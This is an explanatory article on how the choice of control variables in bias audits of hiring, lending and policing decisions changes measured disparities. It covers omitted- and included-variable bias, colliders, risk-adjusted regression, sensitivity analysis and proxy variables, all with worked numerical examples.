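# How the choice of control variables decides whether an AI audit finds bias

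## What it means to control for a variable in a bias audit

A bias audit is a study of whether a decision system produces different results for different groups of people. The system may be software that ranks job applications, a model that scores borrowers, or an office of people following a rulebook. The groups are usually defined by characteristics named in discrimination law, such as race, sex and age, which auditors call protected attributes. The simplest audits compare how each group fared in a set of past decisions. Most audits also hold some other differences between the groups fixed, and that step can decide whether the audit finds bias.

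*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces the word "audit" to field experiments on housing and employment, and notes that people now apply it to almost any empirical study of an algorithm, including studies that only observe outcomes. In an experiment, the researcher can make people alike in advance. The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* describes how Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman sent 38 testers in pairs to bargain for cars at about 150 dealerships. All the testers were between 28 and 32, wore similar clothes, arrived in similar rented cars and followed a script. Black men still received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did. An auditor working from records of past decisions can't arrange such similarities in advance, and has to adjust statistically for the differences between people afterwards.

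### The raw gap and the four-fifths rule

The raw disparity is the difference in outcomes between groups before any such adjustment. In US hiring, auditors usually express it as an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, and three other federal bodies set the customary threshold in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 1978). Under these guidelines, enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning a substantially lower selection rate for some group.

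The agencies' official commentary, the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, gives the example of an employer that hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Dividing the last three rates by 60% gives ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so only the American Indian ratio falls below the 0.80 threshold.

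The agencies call this a rule of thumb, and their own examples show that it can flag gaps it shouldn't and miss gaps it should flag. An employer who picks three of 20 men and one of ten women has an impact ratio of 0.67, but four hires are too few to conclude much from. Auditors therefore use a test of statistical significance. They assume that both groups had the same chance of selection and calculate how often luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the data. By convention, they call the gap significant if this would happen less than 5% of the time. The agencies did not rely primarily on this test because it often misses real, large gaps in small samples.

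A hiring rule can also pass the four-fifths test and still have adverse impact. Suppose a ban on applicants with arrest records disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so their ratio is 0.94, which passes easily. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the sample in their example is large and Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified.

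Even a raw disparity depends on choices about which outcome to count and whom to include in the data. Under the commentary, for instance, a person who voluntarily withdraws is no longer an applicant, and an employer need not compare Black women with white men as separate subgroups. Statisticians call the full set of such choices a specification. It includes the sample, the outcome, the control variables, the mathematical form of the comparison and the significance test.

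### Comparing people who are alike

A control variable is a characteristic that the analyst holds fixed when comparing groups. The gap that remains is the adjusted disparity, which can be very different from the raw gap.

An employer uses one screening tool for two jobs. The tool selects 60% of warehouse applicants and 20% of finance applicants, regardless of group. Group A applies mostly for the warehouse job and group B mostly for the finance job.

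| | Group A applied | Group A selected | Group B applied | Group B selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 800 | 480 (60%) | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| Finance | 200 | 40 (20%) | 800 | 160 (20%) |
| Both jobs | 1,000 | 520 (52%) | 1,000 | 280 (28%) |

Pooled across the two jobs, the selection rate is 52% for group A and 28% for group B, so the impact ratio is 0.54, far below four-fifths. Chance doesn't explain the gap of 24 percentage points, which is about eleven times its standard error (a measure of how much a figure like this varies by chance). Twice the standard error is already enough for significance. Yet within each job the impact ratio is exactly 1. The whole gap comes from where people applied. The share of applicants who applied to the warehouse job is 60 points higher in group A than in group B, and the warehouse selection rate is 40 points higher than the finance rate, which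 together produce the gap (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24).

With one control variable and two jobs, an auditor can do this by reading across the rows. A real file may also record education, experience, location and a test score, and hardly any two applicants will match on all of them. Regression is the standard way of making the comparison anyway. The analyst writes down an equation for the outcome, which for the two jobs would be

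selected = *a* + *b* × (group B) + *c* × (finance).

Here "selected" is 1 for people the tool picked and 0 for everyone else, "group B" is 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of group A, and "finance" is 1 for finance applicants and 0 for the rest. A computer then finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that make the equation's predictions as close as possible to the actual decisions. The auditor cares about *b*, the gap between members of the two groups who are alike on everything else in the equation. Without the finance term, *a* is 0.52 and *b* is −0.24, and this value of *b* is the raw disparity. Adding the finance term gives *a* = 0.60, *b* = 0 and *c* = −0.40, so the measured gap falls from 24 percentage points to zero for the same tool and the same 2,000 people.

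In this example, *b* is an average of the gaps among warehouse and finance applicants. Suppose that the tool picked only 50% of group B's warehouse applicants and everything else stayed the same. The true gaps would be ten points in the warehouse and zero in finance, but the regression would give five, which is wrong for both jobs. An analyst could recover the ten and the zero by adding one more term to the equation to let the gap differ by job.

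Regression also relies on assumptions when it controls for a variable such as years of experience. In the usual equation, each extra year adds the same amount to a person's chances. If almost nobody in group B has more than ten years, the comparison at that level comes from extending a straight line, because there are too few people to compare. *Testing discrimination in practice* warns that regression tests of this kind need strong assumptions about the form of the relationship.

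Controls also make the estimate less precise. In the two-job example, adding the finance term raises the standard error on the group gap from about 2.1 points to 2.5, because the comparison now depends heavily on the 200 people from each group who applied for the job their group seldom applies for. That increase is small, but an auditor who adds twenty controls to a modest dataset can turn a significant gap into a non-significant one without making it any smaller. A report of "no significant disparity after adjustment" may therefore mean only that there was too little data to tell.

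The auditor still has to choose which variables to control for. Leaving out a legitimate difference between the groups can create the appearance of bias, which is called omitted-variable bias. Included-variable bias occurs when the auditor controls for a difference that should not excuse the gap, which can hide real bias. To decide which differences are legitimate, the auditor needs some idea of what the audit is trying to detect.

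### Unequal treatment and unequal effects

US employment law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment occurs when a decision-maker uses a protected attribute, such as by turning someone down because of race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face disadvantages one group more than others without adequate justification.

The second idea dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court decision. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) recounts the history. It is an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on law. Duke Power had required a high-school education or a passing score on a standardised intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The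 lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

An auditor using a regression to test Duke Power for disparate treatment would naturally control for everything the company looked at, including foolish criteria. The regression would compare Black and white applicants with the same schooling and test result, and any remaining gap would suggest that race itself entered the decision. If the company had applied its requirements evenly, the adjusted disparity would be zero, which would be the correct result for a test of disparate treatment.

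The same regression is useless for disparate impact. The complaint is about the diploma requirement, and comparing only people with the same schooling hides any gap that requirement produces. An audit for disparate impact should therefore control only for differences that have some justification in the work. An employer's use of a criterion is not enough to justify controlling for it.

The statute, as Congress amended it in 1991, sets out the argument in three steps. The complainant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. In an auditor's terms, the second step determines whether a variable is a legitimate control.

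There is now a dispute over how hard that step should be. In a June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. On its reading, disparate impact matters only as a sign of likely intentional discrimination, employers need to show only a rational business purpose, and aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are presumed to be job-related. An auditor who adopted that view would accept nearly all of an employer's criteria as legitimate controls, and many adjusted disparities would therefore shrink towards zero.

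The opinion leaves Title VII's disparate-impact provision in force, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it, as the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains. The EEOC had projected a final rescission of its disparate-impact guidelines for November 2026, and the proposal has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Three years earlier, the commission's *Title VII and AI* (2023) had set out how the same framework might apply to AI hiring software.

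### When the employer shaped the applications

In the two-job example, controlling for the job seems sensible because warehouse and finance applicants are competing for different jobs, and the tool treats everyone within each job alike. Most people would say that the adjusted figure is the fair one and that the 0.54 is an artefact of pooling the two jobs.

Suppose the employer's recruiters had been telling people in group B that the warehouse had no openings and pointing them towards finance. Suppose also that without this steering, group B would have applied as group A did, 800 to the warehouse and 200 to finance. At the same selection rates, the tool would have picked 520 of them instead of 280, so group B lost 240 places because of the steering. If the number of places in each job is fixed, the two groups would have split the 800 places evenly, so group B would have had 400 and its loss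 is 120. On either assumption, the two groups would have received the same number of places without the steering.

The table hasn't changed, so the regression still returns *b* = 0, and that result is still true of the tool. But it is no longer evidence in the employer's favour, because the employer partly created the variable that accounts for the gap. Auditors call such a control a tainted variable. Pay audits have the same problem. *Testing discrimination in practice* gives the example of a company whose gender pay gap disappears once the analyst controls for college grades and performance reviews, which leaves open why the reviews differ by gender.

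Using the raw disparity instead can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the recruiters diverted only 300 of group B's 800 finance applicants, and the other 500 wanted finance all along. Without the steering, group B would have sent 500 applications to each job and had 400 people selected, a rate of 40% against group A's 52%. The employer would then be responsible for half of the 24-point gap, and the other half would reflect what people chose to apply for. The raw disparity overstates the employer's part, which the adjusted disparity leaves out entirely. The selection file records where people applied but not why, so to work out how much of the gap the steering caused, an auditor would need the recruiters' messages, the targeting records for the job advertisements, or the applicants' own accounts.

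The Supreme Court faced a version of this problem in *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989). Workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that the cannery jobs went mostly to nonwhite workers and the better noncannery jobs mostly to white ones. An appeals court had thought those raw figures were enough to start a case, but the Supreme Court required the workers to identify the specific practice that had caused the imbalance. By that standard, a group B applicant who challenges the screening tool will lose, but one who challenges the steering may well win. If the recruiters chose whom to steer by group, the steering claim is one of disparate treatment.

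The Uniform Guidelines support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Agencies measure adverse impact job by job, so they start from the adjusted figure. Under the EEOC text, they can also find adverse impact in "smaller differences" where an employer has disproportionately discouraged applicants from one group, and they can examine more closely a procedure that prolongs job assignments left over from earlier discrimination. The EEOC commentary gives the example of a factory that traditionally hired Black workers as labourers and only white workers as skilled craftsmen. It is doubtful that the clause on discouragement would cover the two-job example, because the difference within each job there is zero rather than small.

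An audit's findings therefore depend heavily on where it begins and ends. Vecchione and colleagues argue that audits capture single moments in a longer process. They cite a review of more than 100 experimental studies of racial discrimination in hiring, of which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. The rest mostly stopped at the invitation to interview and missed substantial discrimination that came later. Steering happens earlier, before the tool has assessed anyone. A vendor testing whether its software is even-handed can reasonably begin the audit when an application arrives, but a person in group B who never heard about the warehouse jobs would begin it sooner.

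A statistician can correctly compute the gap with or without controlling for the job. But the calculation doesn't determine which comparison is the right one, or whether the auditor, the employer, a regulator or a judge should decide.

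## Why leaving a variable out and putting one in can both mislead

In the two-job example, the gap of 24 points that disappeared was the job's effect on a person's chances times the group difference in where people applied. The same arithmetic holds for every regression that an analyst fits by least squares, the usual method:

gap without the control = gap with the control + (effect of the control on the outcome) × (group difference in the control).

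Statisticians call this Cochran's formula, and economists call it the omitted-variable-bias formula (*Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding*, 2022). It holds exactly in any dataset, however the data were generated. Two experts using the same data and variables should therefore agree on every term, but they can still disagree about which of the two gaps measures discrimination.

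### Two pay gaps with the same arithmetic

The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for US judges, describes a typical dispute over pay. The employer argues that salary depends on education and experience, and the employee argues that sex still matters after accounting for both.

Suppose that women at a company earn $6,000 a year less than men on average. Each year of experience adds $4,000 to a salary, and the women have one year less of it. In thousands of dollars, the formula gives

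−6 = −2 + 4 × (−1).

If everyone gained this experience before joining, the company had no influence over it. If the experience also makes people better at the work, it legitimately explains $4,000 of the gap and leaves $2,000 as possible discrimination. An analyst who ignored experience would report the full gap of −$6,000, and that estimate would have omitted-variable bias.

Suppose instead that the control is a rating that managers give their staff. Each extra point adds $4,000 to a salary, and managers rate women one point lower on average. The formula again gives −6 = −2 + 4 × (−1), and the regression output could be identical to the first case. But if managers rate women a point lower for the same work, the rating is one way the company underpays them. The right figure is then −6, and an analyst who controlled for the rating and reported −2 would commit included-variable bias.

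The rating might also be fair, in which case −2 is right. If half of the one-point difference reflects the work and half reflects the managers' bias, the answer is −2 + 4 × (−0.5) = −4. The pay file doesn't show how much of the difference is bias, so an analyst would need evidence about the ratings, such as sales figures that managers don't control, or the scores that the same work receives from people who don't know who did it. The experts in the Harvard admissions case disagreed over a similar control, the university's "personal rating" of applicants.

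A worker's experience can also reflect earlier discrimination. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025), in *Systemic Discrimination*, distinguish the direct effect of a person's group on a decision from the indirect effect of discrimination in other decisions. In one of their field experiments, racial discrimination built up over several rounds of hiring. Employers discriminated more against inexperienced workers, which made it harder for them to gain the experience that later employers rewarded. In a labour market like that, −2 might still be the right figure for the company being audited, while the figure for the whole market would be closer to −6.

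*Treatment effects without multicollinearity?* (2024) applies this distinction to earnings. It puts the direct effect of being Black at $2,230 a year and the total effect at $3,740. The remaining difference of about $1,510 comes through differences in people's backgrounds, so controlling for those backgrounds would hide about 40% of the total. It is harder to establish whether the $1,510 is discrimination, because the framework compares people with the same initial qualifications, which researchers can't observe.

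Even a legitimate control removes less bias when the company's records contain errors. If random errors account for half of the variation in recorded experience within each group, the regression would estimate the value of a year at $2,000 instead of $4,000. The average difference between the groups would still be one year, so the adjusted gap would be −$4,000 instead of −$2,000. Half of the omitted-variable bias would remain even though the analyst had controlled for experience.

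### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Researchers often draw their assumptions as a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. They have to base the arrows on knowledge of how the decisions were made, because a regression only measures associations between variables.

A confounder is a common cause of the two things under study. Whited, Swanquist and colleagues (2022), in *Out of Control*, a paper on accounting research, give an example in which a company's performance affects both its share price and its executives' pay:

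share price ← performance → executive pay.

A researcher who wants to know whether a higher share price raises executive pay should control for performance. Otherwise, they will credit the share price with pay rises that good performance caused.

A mediator lies on the path from cause to effect. In the same example, the share price also affects pay directly, because part of the pay is in shares:

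performance → share price → executive pay.

A researcher who wants the full effect of performance on pay should not control for the share price, since that would remove the part of the effect that runs through the share price. So the right controls depend on the question, even when the data and the diagram stay the same. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives an example closer to a bias audit. In graduate admissions at Berkeley, gender may have influenced which department people applied to, and the department influenced their chances of admission.

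True confounders are rare in bias audits, because almost nothing causes a person's race or sex. Whited and colleagues recommend, as a rule of thumb, controlling only for variables that were already fixed when the treatment occurred. If the treatment is being born a woman, that rule excludes education, experience and nearly everything else in a personnel file. An auditor can avoid this problem by defining the treatment as starting when the decision-maker learns who the applicant is. Experience gained before then can serve as a control, but a manager's later rating is a possible mediator.

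That approach suits tests for disparate treatment but can fail in tests for disparate impact. It would let an auditor control for the diploma in the Duke Power case, because workers had or lacked one before the company considered them for promotion. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) discusses this case and credits the term "included-variable bias" to Ian Ayres, one of the researchers on the car-dealership experiment.

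Their supporting material includes a simplified model of the case. Only workers with a diploma can be promoted, and their chances rise with experience, from zero for the newest worker to certainty for the longest-serving. The two groups have the same distribution of experience, but 70% of white workers and 30% of Black workers have a diploma. Workers with a diploma have a 50% chance of promotion on average, so the company promotes 35% of white workers and 15% of Black workers. A regression that controls for both experience and the diploma finds no racial gap, while one that controls only for experience finds a gap of 20 percentage points.

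Auditors of software often run into this problem because many algorithms never receive race as an input. An auditor who controls correctly for everything such an algorithm uses will always find an adjusted gap of zero, even if its criteria are pointless.

Included-variable bias can also hide intentional discrimination. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, an earlier draft by Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019), gives the example of redlining, in which lenders deny mortgages to people from minority neighbourhoods. An analyst who controlled for neighbourhood would find no racial gap, even if lenders had chosen the neighbourhoods because of race.

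A collider is a common effect of two other variables, and controlling for it can create a relationship that does not otherwise exist. In the textbook's example, two unrelated diseases can each put a person in hospital:

first disease → hospital ← second disease.

Among hospital patients, someone without the first disease is more likely to have the second, since they must have been admitted for some reason. The two diseases therefore appear negatively related, although they are independent in the general population. Controlling for a collider can even reverse the sign of a result. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, gives an example where one variable has a true effect of 0.20 on another, but controlling for a collider changes the estimate to −0.19.

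An auditor can make this mistake without adding any control at all. As *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains, a study that contains only people who passed some selection has in effect controlled for the selection. Take an employer with 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and suppose that half of each group are strong candidates. The first screen lets through everyone in group A but only the strong candidates in group B. A hiring panel then sees the people who passed:

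| | Reached the panel | Hired |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, strong | 500 | 300 (60%) |
| Group A, other | 500 | 100 (20%) |
| Group B, strong | 500 | 200 (40%) |

The panel hires 40% of the candidates it sees from each group. An auditor who has only the panel's file, with no measure of candidates' strength, would calculate an impact ratio of 1. Yet the panel is 20 percentage points less likely to hire a strong candidate from group B than an equally strong one from group A. The screen's bias left group B with a stronger pool of candidates, and this hid the panel's bias. Among all applicants, the employer hired 40% of group A and 20% of group B.

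Adding more controls is therefore not a safe default, although it is common. Whited and colleagues reviewed studies in three leading accounting journals and found that the average number of variables in a regression rose from between four and six in 1980–2000 to 16 in 2020. They also warn against judging a regression by how well it predicts the outcome. A biased manager's rating may predict salaries very well, but adding it would hide part of the discrimination.

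### Adjusting for risk alone

The diploma in the simplified model didn't predict job performance, so it was easy to leave out, but most variables in practice are somewhat informative. A diploma probably predicts performance a little, and an employer may still give it far too much weight. An analyst who controls for the diploma treats all of that weight as justified, while one who leaves it out treats none of it as justified. Ayres suggested including such variables but capping their effects at a justifiable level, though each cap is difficult to choose and defend.

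Jung and colleagues propose a method called risk-adjusted regression, which has three steps:

1. Estimate each person's "risk", meaning the expected value of whatever the decision is supposed to achieve. For a loan this might be the expected profit, and for a job the applicant's expected productivity. The estimate can use all the available information, including proxies for race.
2. Compare the decisions for people in different groups who have the same estimated risk, with no other control variables.
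3. Calculate how far the result could change if the risk estimates are wrong.

They tested the method on 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York City police between 2008 and 2011, a practice that a federal court had examined in a separate trial. After stopping someone, an officer could frisk them, which means patting down their outer clothing, on suspicion that they had a weapon. Risk here is the probability that the person was carrying one. The regression in the second step is

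frisked = *a* + *b* × (Black) + *c* × (Hispanic) + *d* × (risk),

with white pedestrians as the comparison group. Officers also recorded reasons for each stop, such as "furtive movements". Suppose that furtive movements made a frisk 20 points more likely but had nothing to do with weapons. A regression with every recorded variable would treat those 20 points as a legitimate difference. In a risk-adjusted regression, furtive movements count only as far as they help to predict a weapon.

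The researchers trained their risk model on frisks from 2008 and 2009, where they knew whether the officer had found a weapon. They then used it to estimate the risk of everyone stopped in 2010 and 2011. Officers had frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. The gap depends heavily on the adjustment:

| Adjustment | Black–white gap | Hispanic–white gap |
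|---|---|---|
| None | 13 points | 14 points |
| All recorded variables | 3 to 4 points | 3 to 4 points |
| Estimated risk only | about 15 points | about 15 points |

Adjusting for risk widens the gap because the white pedestrians were the most likely to be armed. Their average estimated risk was 2.7%, against 1.5% for Black pedestrians and 1.7% for Hispanic pedestrians. In the formula, the raw Black–white gap of 13 points is roughly the adjusted gap of 15 points minus 2 points for the difference in risk.

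The adjusted gap of 3 to 4 points suggests that officers treated people differently by race even when the recorded circumstances were the same, which is evidence of disparate treatment. The adjusted gap of 15 points also includes the effect of relying on circumstances that were more common among Black and Hispanic pedestrians but did little to predict whether someone had a weapon. That makes it the better measure of disparate impact, as long as the risk estimates are sound. Neither gap covers the decision to stop someone, because the data include only people whom officers stopped.

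A single figure can also hide differences between people at low and high risk. Officers frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than white pedestrians at every level of risk, so that comparison holds however an analyst averages across the levels. But they frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than low-risk Black people, and the reverse was true at high risk. Whether Black or Hispanic people fared worse overall therefore depends on how much weight the analyst gives each level.

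### What counts as risk, and who measures it

Risk-adjusted regression needs a measurable objective. Frisks suit the method unusually well, because the law allows frisks only for officer safety, and a frisk usually shows whether the person had a weapon. Jung and colleagues accept that the method is harder to apply in college admissions, where decision-makers care about several things that are hard to quantify.

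Risk is also difficult to define in hiring. An auditor could define it as an applicant's expected productivity, but many companies measure productivity through performance reviews. If managers underrate women, a model trained on their reviews will predict that women are less productive, and a regression that adjusts for this prediction will hide the managers' bias. This is the rating problem again, but it is harder to see because the biased rating is inside the risk score. Similarly, Bohren and colleagues point out in a 2022 draft of their paper that discriminatory policing can create racial differences in criminal records, so an employer who applies a race-neutral rule about those records can turn away equally qualified people of different races at different rates.

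The risk estimates can be wrong even when the outcome is recorded accurately. An officer learns whether someone has a weapon only by frisking them, so the model was trained only on people who were frisked. *Fair and Effective Policing for Neighborhood Safety* argues that officers' choices about whom to check make stop-and-frisk records unrepresentative, and that models trained on those records can be biased as a result.

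In New York, this could have made the 15-point figure too high. Officers frisked a smaller share of white pedestrians, so they may have picked out the white people who looked most suspicious in ways that the form didn't capture. The model would then overestimate the risk for white people overall, because those whom officers frisked would be more likely to have a weapon than those they didn't. The model's predictions matched the actual weapon rates for each racial group, but researchers could check this only for people officers had frisked.

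The formula limits how much this matters. If the three groups really had the same average risk, the adjusted gaps would equal the raw gaps of 13 and 14 points, so the finding that adjustment widens the gaps is fragile. For the gaps to shrink to 3 or 4 points, the Black and Hispanic pedestrians would have to have been more likely to carry weapons than the white pedestrians, the opposite of what the estimates show.

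### How large an error would change the answer

The third step is a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to change the conclusion. In the first pay example, experience explained $4,000 of the gap and left $2,000 unexplained. To account for the rest, an unmeasured factor would have to explain half as much of the gap as experience does. The company can then suggest such a factor, and both sides can argue about whether it is plausible.

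For the police stops, Jung and colleagues set a limit on the average difference between true and estimated risk. They then compute the smallest and largest racial gaps possible within that limit, given the weapon rates among frisked people. To choose a realistic limit, they deleted 20 of the fields officers used to record the circumstances of each stop and re-estimated everyone's risk. The estimates moved by 0.7 percentage points on average, which is large when only 1.7% of frisks turn up a weapon. If the original estimates were wrong by that much, the gap would still be more than 7.5 points for both Black and Hispanic pedestrians.

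This is good evidence that missing information of that kind does not explain the whole gap, but weaker evidence about who got frisked. The 0.7-point figure comes from comparing two models that both learned from frisked people, so it leaves out any error the models share. The real average error could be larger.

A common alternative sensitivity analysis reports a "robustness value", which *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) explains as a kind of minimum strength for the missing factor. In a bias audit, a robustness value of 10% would mean that a missing factor could erase the gap if it explained 10% of the remaining variation in both group membership and the outcome. A factor that explained less of one would have to explain more of the other. Jung and colleagues did not use this method because it adds true risk to the regression alongside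 estimated risk, and they wanted to know what would happen if true risk replaced estimated risk.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that each scale for the missing factor gives a different test of robustness, so the choice of method matters. It also notes that the data alone can't rule out an omitted-variable bias of zero. An auditor therefore has to use outside knowledge to justify the assumed size of the error, and so does a company that calls a finding fragile.

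A result that is robust for a whole city can also be fragile in parts of it. Officers in busy precincts might frisk only the riskiest people they stop, which would be a legitimate reason for frisk rates to differ between neighbourhoods. To allow for this, Jung and colleagues divided the city's 76 precincts into three sets by the racial make-up of the people stopped, and found broadly similar gaps in each. But in the precincts where at least 97% of the people stopped were not white, an average error of 0.7 points in the risk estimates could reverse the direction of the gap, or could mean that the true gap is about ten times as large as estimated.

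## Proxy variables and the problem of deciding which differences are legitimate

In New York, the precinct where a stop happens can be a legitimate reason for frisk rates to differ, but it is also closely tied to the race of the person stopped. Analysts call such a variable a proxy for race, and an auditor has to decide whether to control for it. "Proxy" can also mean an estimate of a person's race, usually made from surname and address, when a dataset doesn't record it. The auditor then has to work out how much errors in the estimate distort the measured gap between racial groups.

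### Three ways to treat a postcode

Postcodes are the standard example of a proxy in lending. Suppose a model approves or rejects loan applications from two postcodes, North and South, without receiving anyone's race. An auditor uses everything in the file, including the postcode, to estimate each applicant's risk of default, and sorts applicants into low and high risk. The model approves low-risk applicants more often, but it also approves applicants from North at a rate 20 percentage points higher than applicants from South with the same risk.

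| | Approval rate | Group A applicants | Group B applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, low risk | 90% | 600 | 150 |
| North, high risk | 50% | 200 | 50 |
| South, low risk | 70% | 100 | 400 |
| South, high risk | 30% | 100 | 400 |
| Approved overall | | 740 (74%) | 560 (56%) |

An auditor who ignores postcode will report the raw gap of 18 points. One who adjusts for it will report no gap, because the model approves 80% of each group in North and 50% of each group in South. A third auditor might compare only people with the same estimated risk, as in risk-adjusted regression. The model approves 87% of group A and 75% of group B among low-risk applicants, and 43% and 32% among high-risk applicants, so this auditor would report a gap of 11 or 12 points. This method adjusts for postcode only to the extent that postcode helps predict default.

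The third figure is easiest to justify in lending, where US courts accept creditworthiness as a reason for unequal outcomes, as Bartlett, Morse and colleagues explain in *Algorithmic Accountability*. But the figure is only as reliable as the risk estimate behind it. If lenders used to charge people in South higher interest, more of them would have defaulted for that reason, and a model trained on those defaults would mistake the effect of the higher interest for the borrowers' own risk.

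### Conditional demographic parity

Each of the three auditors is checking a version of the same condition, which computer scientists call conditional demographic parity:

P(approved | group A, *L* = *l*) = P(approved | group B, *L* = *l*) for every value *l*.

Here *L* is the conditioning set, the variables that may legitimately account for a difference. The lender's model passes if *L* is the postcode, with or without risk, and fails if *L* is risk alone or empty. Adding a variable can also turn a pass into a failure. The hiring panel in the earlier example hired 40% of the candidates it saw from each group, so it passes with no controls but fails once *L* includes the candidates' strength.

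We can't use mathematics to choose *L*, because the equation is well defined for every choice and the data only show for which choices it holds. As with the recruiters' steering, the table would look the same whether people chose freely where to live or estate agents kept group B out of North. A causal diagram could record what the estate agents did, but someone would still have to decide whether a lender may benefit from their actions.

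Better statistical tests still require the auditor to decide which features are legitimate. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) presents a test for rankings whose formula the auditor can't see. The auditor supplies a list of legitimate features, and the test removes whatever they explain from both the ranking and the protected attribute, then looks for any remaining association. The test doesn't assume straight-line relationships, so it can find patterns that an ordinary regression would miss.

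The same problem arises in audits of text generators. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, asked six language models to invent a US chief executive, 30 times each. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women make up 33.0% of US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents. The size of the discrepancy therefore depends on which population the characters should resemble, which an auditor can't determine by generating more characters.

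### Removing the proxy from the model

Gillis (2022) argues in *The Input Fallacy* that a lender often cannot avoid the dispute over controls by deleting a variable such as postcode from its model. She built a hypothetical lender from records of Boston mortgage applications, with simulated defaults, and deleted race along with the ten variables most correlated with it. The gap in predicted risk between white and non-white borrowers shrank but did not disappear, because combinations of the remaining variables still carried information about race.

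Gillis also measured how well ordinary mortgage variables predict protected attributes, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They predicted a borrower's age group with a score of 0.84 and marital status with 0.90. According to the article's text, they also predicted whether a borrower was Black better than postcodes did, but the printed scores, 0.86 for postcodes and 0.79 for the mortgage variables, show the opposite and may be swapped. Either way, deleting the postcode would leave a lot of information about race in the file.

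Removing race itself from a model's inputs can widen the gap between its predictions for different groups. In another of Gillis's simulations, ability is equally common in all groups, but colleges discriminate against minority applicants. A lender who sees only college attendance will overestimate the risk of minority borrowers. A model that also receives race can learn that not attending college is a weaker sign of low ability for minority borrowers, which brings its predictions for the two groups closer together. Using race this way may be unlawful, and Gillis does not claim that it always narrows the gap.

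### A test for each input

Bartlett and colleagues propose the input accountability test, a rule for deciding which inputs a model may use. They base it on *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a 1977 Supreme Court case about a prison system that required guards to meet a minimum height and weight. The prison system said it needed strong guards. The Court accepted strength as a legitimate aim but rejected the requirement, because the prison system had not shown how height and weight related to the strength the job required.

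The test starts from a legitimate target, here strength, and splits the input into two parts:

height = α × strength + ε.

The number α measures how height rises with strength, and ε is the part of a person's height that strength does not explain. If ε is unrelated to gender, the prison may use height, even if fewer women than men qualify. If ε is systematically lower for women, the height rule penalises women who are strong enough for the job, and the prison must drop it.

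The researchers tried this on a simulated prison with 800 employees and 1,200 applicants. A minimum height of 5 feet 10 inches rejected 93% of the women and 61% of the men. The simulated women were also weaker on average, so that gap alone doesn't show that height is a bad measure. But after accounting for strength, women were still about 35 percentage points less likely to meet the height rule, so height failed the test. A measure of muscle mass passed, with a difference of about one percentage point that could easily be due to chance.

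In the lending example, the postcode fails the test because 14% of low-risk applicants in group A live in South, compared with 73% in group B. The lender would therefore have to drop the postcode, even though it helps to predict default. The result would be the same if the model added two points for living in North instead of 20, because the test doesn't depend on how much weight the model gives the postcode.

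Gillis mainly objects to this strictness. She doubts that even traditional credit variables would pass, in which case lenders might be unable to set individual prices at all. Less accurate predictions could also shut out borrowers with little credit history. Bartlett and colleagues accept some loss of accuracy, and argue that US discrimination law has long accepted it too. In their view, a ban on height would push the prison to measure strength directly. But lenders have no test of whether someone will repay that is comparable to a physical exam for strength.

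The test also needs an accurate target. If the prison used managers' ratings in place of strength, and managers underrated women, a biased input could pass. Bartlett and colleagues suggest checking the target against a second measure, and in their simulation a comparison with muscle mass revealed the bias in the ratings. An unbiased measure can also fail the test when the sample is very large. With two million simulated employees, one failed the usual significance test over a difference of 0.13 points.

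Someone must also choose the target. A lender could try to predict profit, which depends partly on whether a borrower will shop around for a better rate. Bartlett and colleagues say that courts would not accept this as a reason for charging minority borrowers more. An input that predicts which borrowers won't shop around could pass the test if the target is profit but fail if the target is creditworthiness.

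### What it means to use a proxy

People who disagree about whether a postcode is a proxy may be making different claims. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, separates several of them, which can be applied to the lender's model:

| Claim | Is it true of the postcode? |
|---|---|
| It predicts race. | Yes: 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in North. |
| It affects decisions. | Yes, by 20 points at the same risk. |
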